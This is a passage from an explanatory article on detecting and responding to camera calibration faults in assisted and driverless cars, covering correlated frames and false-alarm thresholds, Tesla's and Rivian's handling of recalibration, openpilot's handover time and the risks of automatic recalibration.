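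All of this assumes that the frames are independent, but successive frames from a car are not, because the car moves only 2 m between frames at 20 m/s and ten frames a second. If the confidences of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily as frames get further apart in time, 100 frames carry about as much information about the average confidence as five independent ones.

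For five independent images, Sun and Lampert give a threshold of 0.86 for one false alarm in 10,000 tests, and 0.34 for one in two. A monitor that kept the threshold of 0.22 would therefore raise a false alarm in more than half of its tests, or over 180 times an hour. The equivalence is rough, but it shows that the formula's false-alarm rate is useless for consecutive frames.

The problem is even worse when the car is waiting at a red light, because all 100 frames may look the same and produce the same confidence. A batch of identical values always has a gap of at least 0.5, so the alarm goes off even though nothing is wrong.

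The monitor could instead take one frame every ten seconds and skip frames when the car is stopped. A batch of 100 then takes nearly 17 minutes of driving, and the fleet's false alarms fall to 36 a day if frames ten seconds apart are independent. They often aren't, because a snowstorm or a long motorway drive can make a whole batch unusual. Requiring three alarms in a row doesn't solve this, because the same conditions can affect all three batches.

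Engineers can get a more realistic threshold by running the monitor on complete drives from cars known to be set up correctly and counting the false alarms. Comparing a car with others on the same road at the same time would also help distinguish a loose camera, which affects only one car, from snow, which affects them all.

### What the car should do after an alarm

Warning the driver is the mildest response, though it isn't an option in a robotaxi, which has no driver. A warning leaves the car able to drive and brake, which is sensible when most alarms are false, but the driver may ignore the message or not understand it.

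The car can also switch off the functions that depend on the suspect sensor, though carmakers differ on which ones. Tesla makes some features, including automatic emergency braking, unavailable until the cameras finish calibrating, which typically takes 20 to 25 miles. Rivian, a US electric carmaker, expects its first calibration on the road to take 15 to 60 minutes. Highway Assist may not start during that time, but Rivian expects its active safety features to keep working.

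Rivian's choice risks braking based on wrong distances, while Tesla's leaves the driver, who may not know it, without emergency braking. Tesla displays a message when a driver tries to use an unavailable feature, but drivers don't try to use emergency braking until they need it, so the calibration progress indicator on the instrument panel is the more useful warning.

Handing control back to the driver quickly can be dangerous too. At 30 m/s, a car travels 90 m in the three seconds that openpilot allows before it disengages. That may be enough time for an attentive driver on a straight road, but not for a distracted driver in a bend.

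A car without a driver may have to stop. If it pulls over using the same faulty camera, a yaw error could make it misjudge the edge of the road, while stopping in its lane on a motorway risks a collision from behind. A separate radar or lidar could guide the stop if the fault doesn't affect it too. The strength of the alarm doesn't indicate how urgently the car needs to stop, since effects on a recording poorly predicted failures in the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

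Recalibration can remove the error instead of working around it. Tesla's service guide *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot* instructs technicians to delete the old calibration whenever a camera's position has changed, to reduce the risk of unwanted Autopilot behaviour. Someone then has to drive the car manually for up to 100 miles with limited Autopilot functions. Rivian's software avoids most of these interruptions by adjusting continuously. It aligns the cameras with each other when the car is stationary and with the direction of travel at speeds between 5 and 70 mph.

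Automatic recalibration can make things worse if it corrects the wrong sensor or treats a wrong focal length as a moved camera. It does not fix swapped colours. Even a correct new calibration record may worsen the performance of a model that has never trained with the camera in that position. Hashimoto and colleagues found an error of 6.61 m in such a case.

Correcting the camera's angle in software can also hide a mechanical fault, because the software may keep making corrections while a loose bracket gets looser. The car should therefore log its corrections and signal that it needs a repair when they become frequent. One correction after a windscreen replacement is normal, but weekly corrections mean that the bracket needs tightening.
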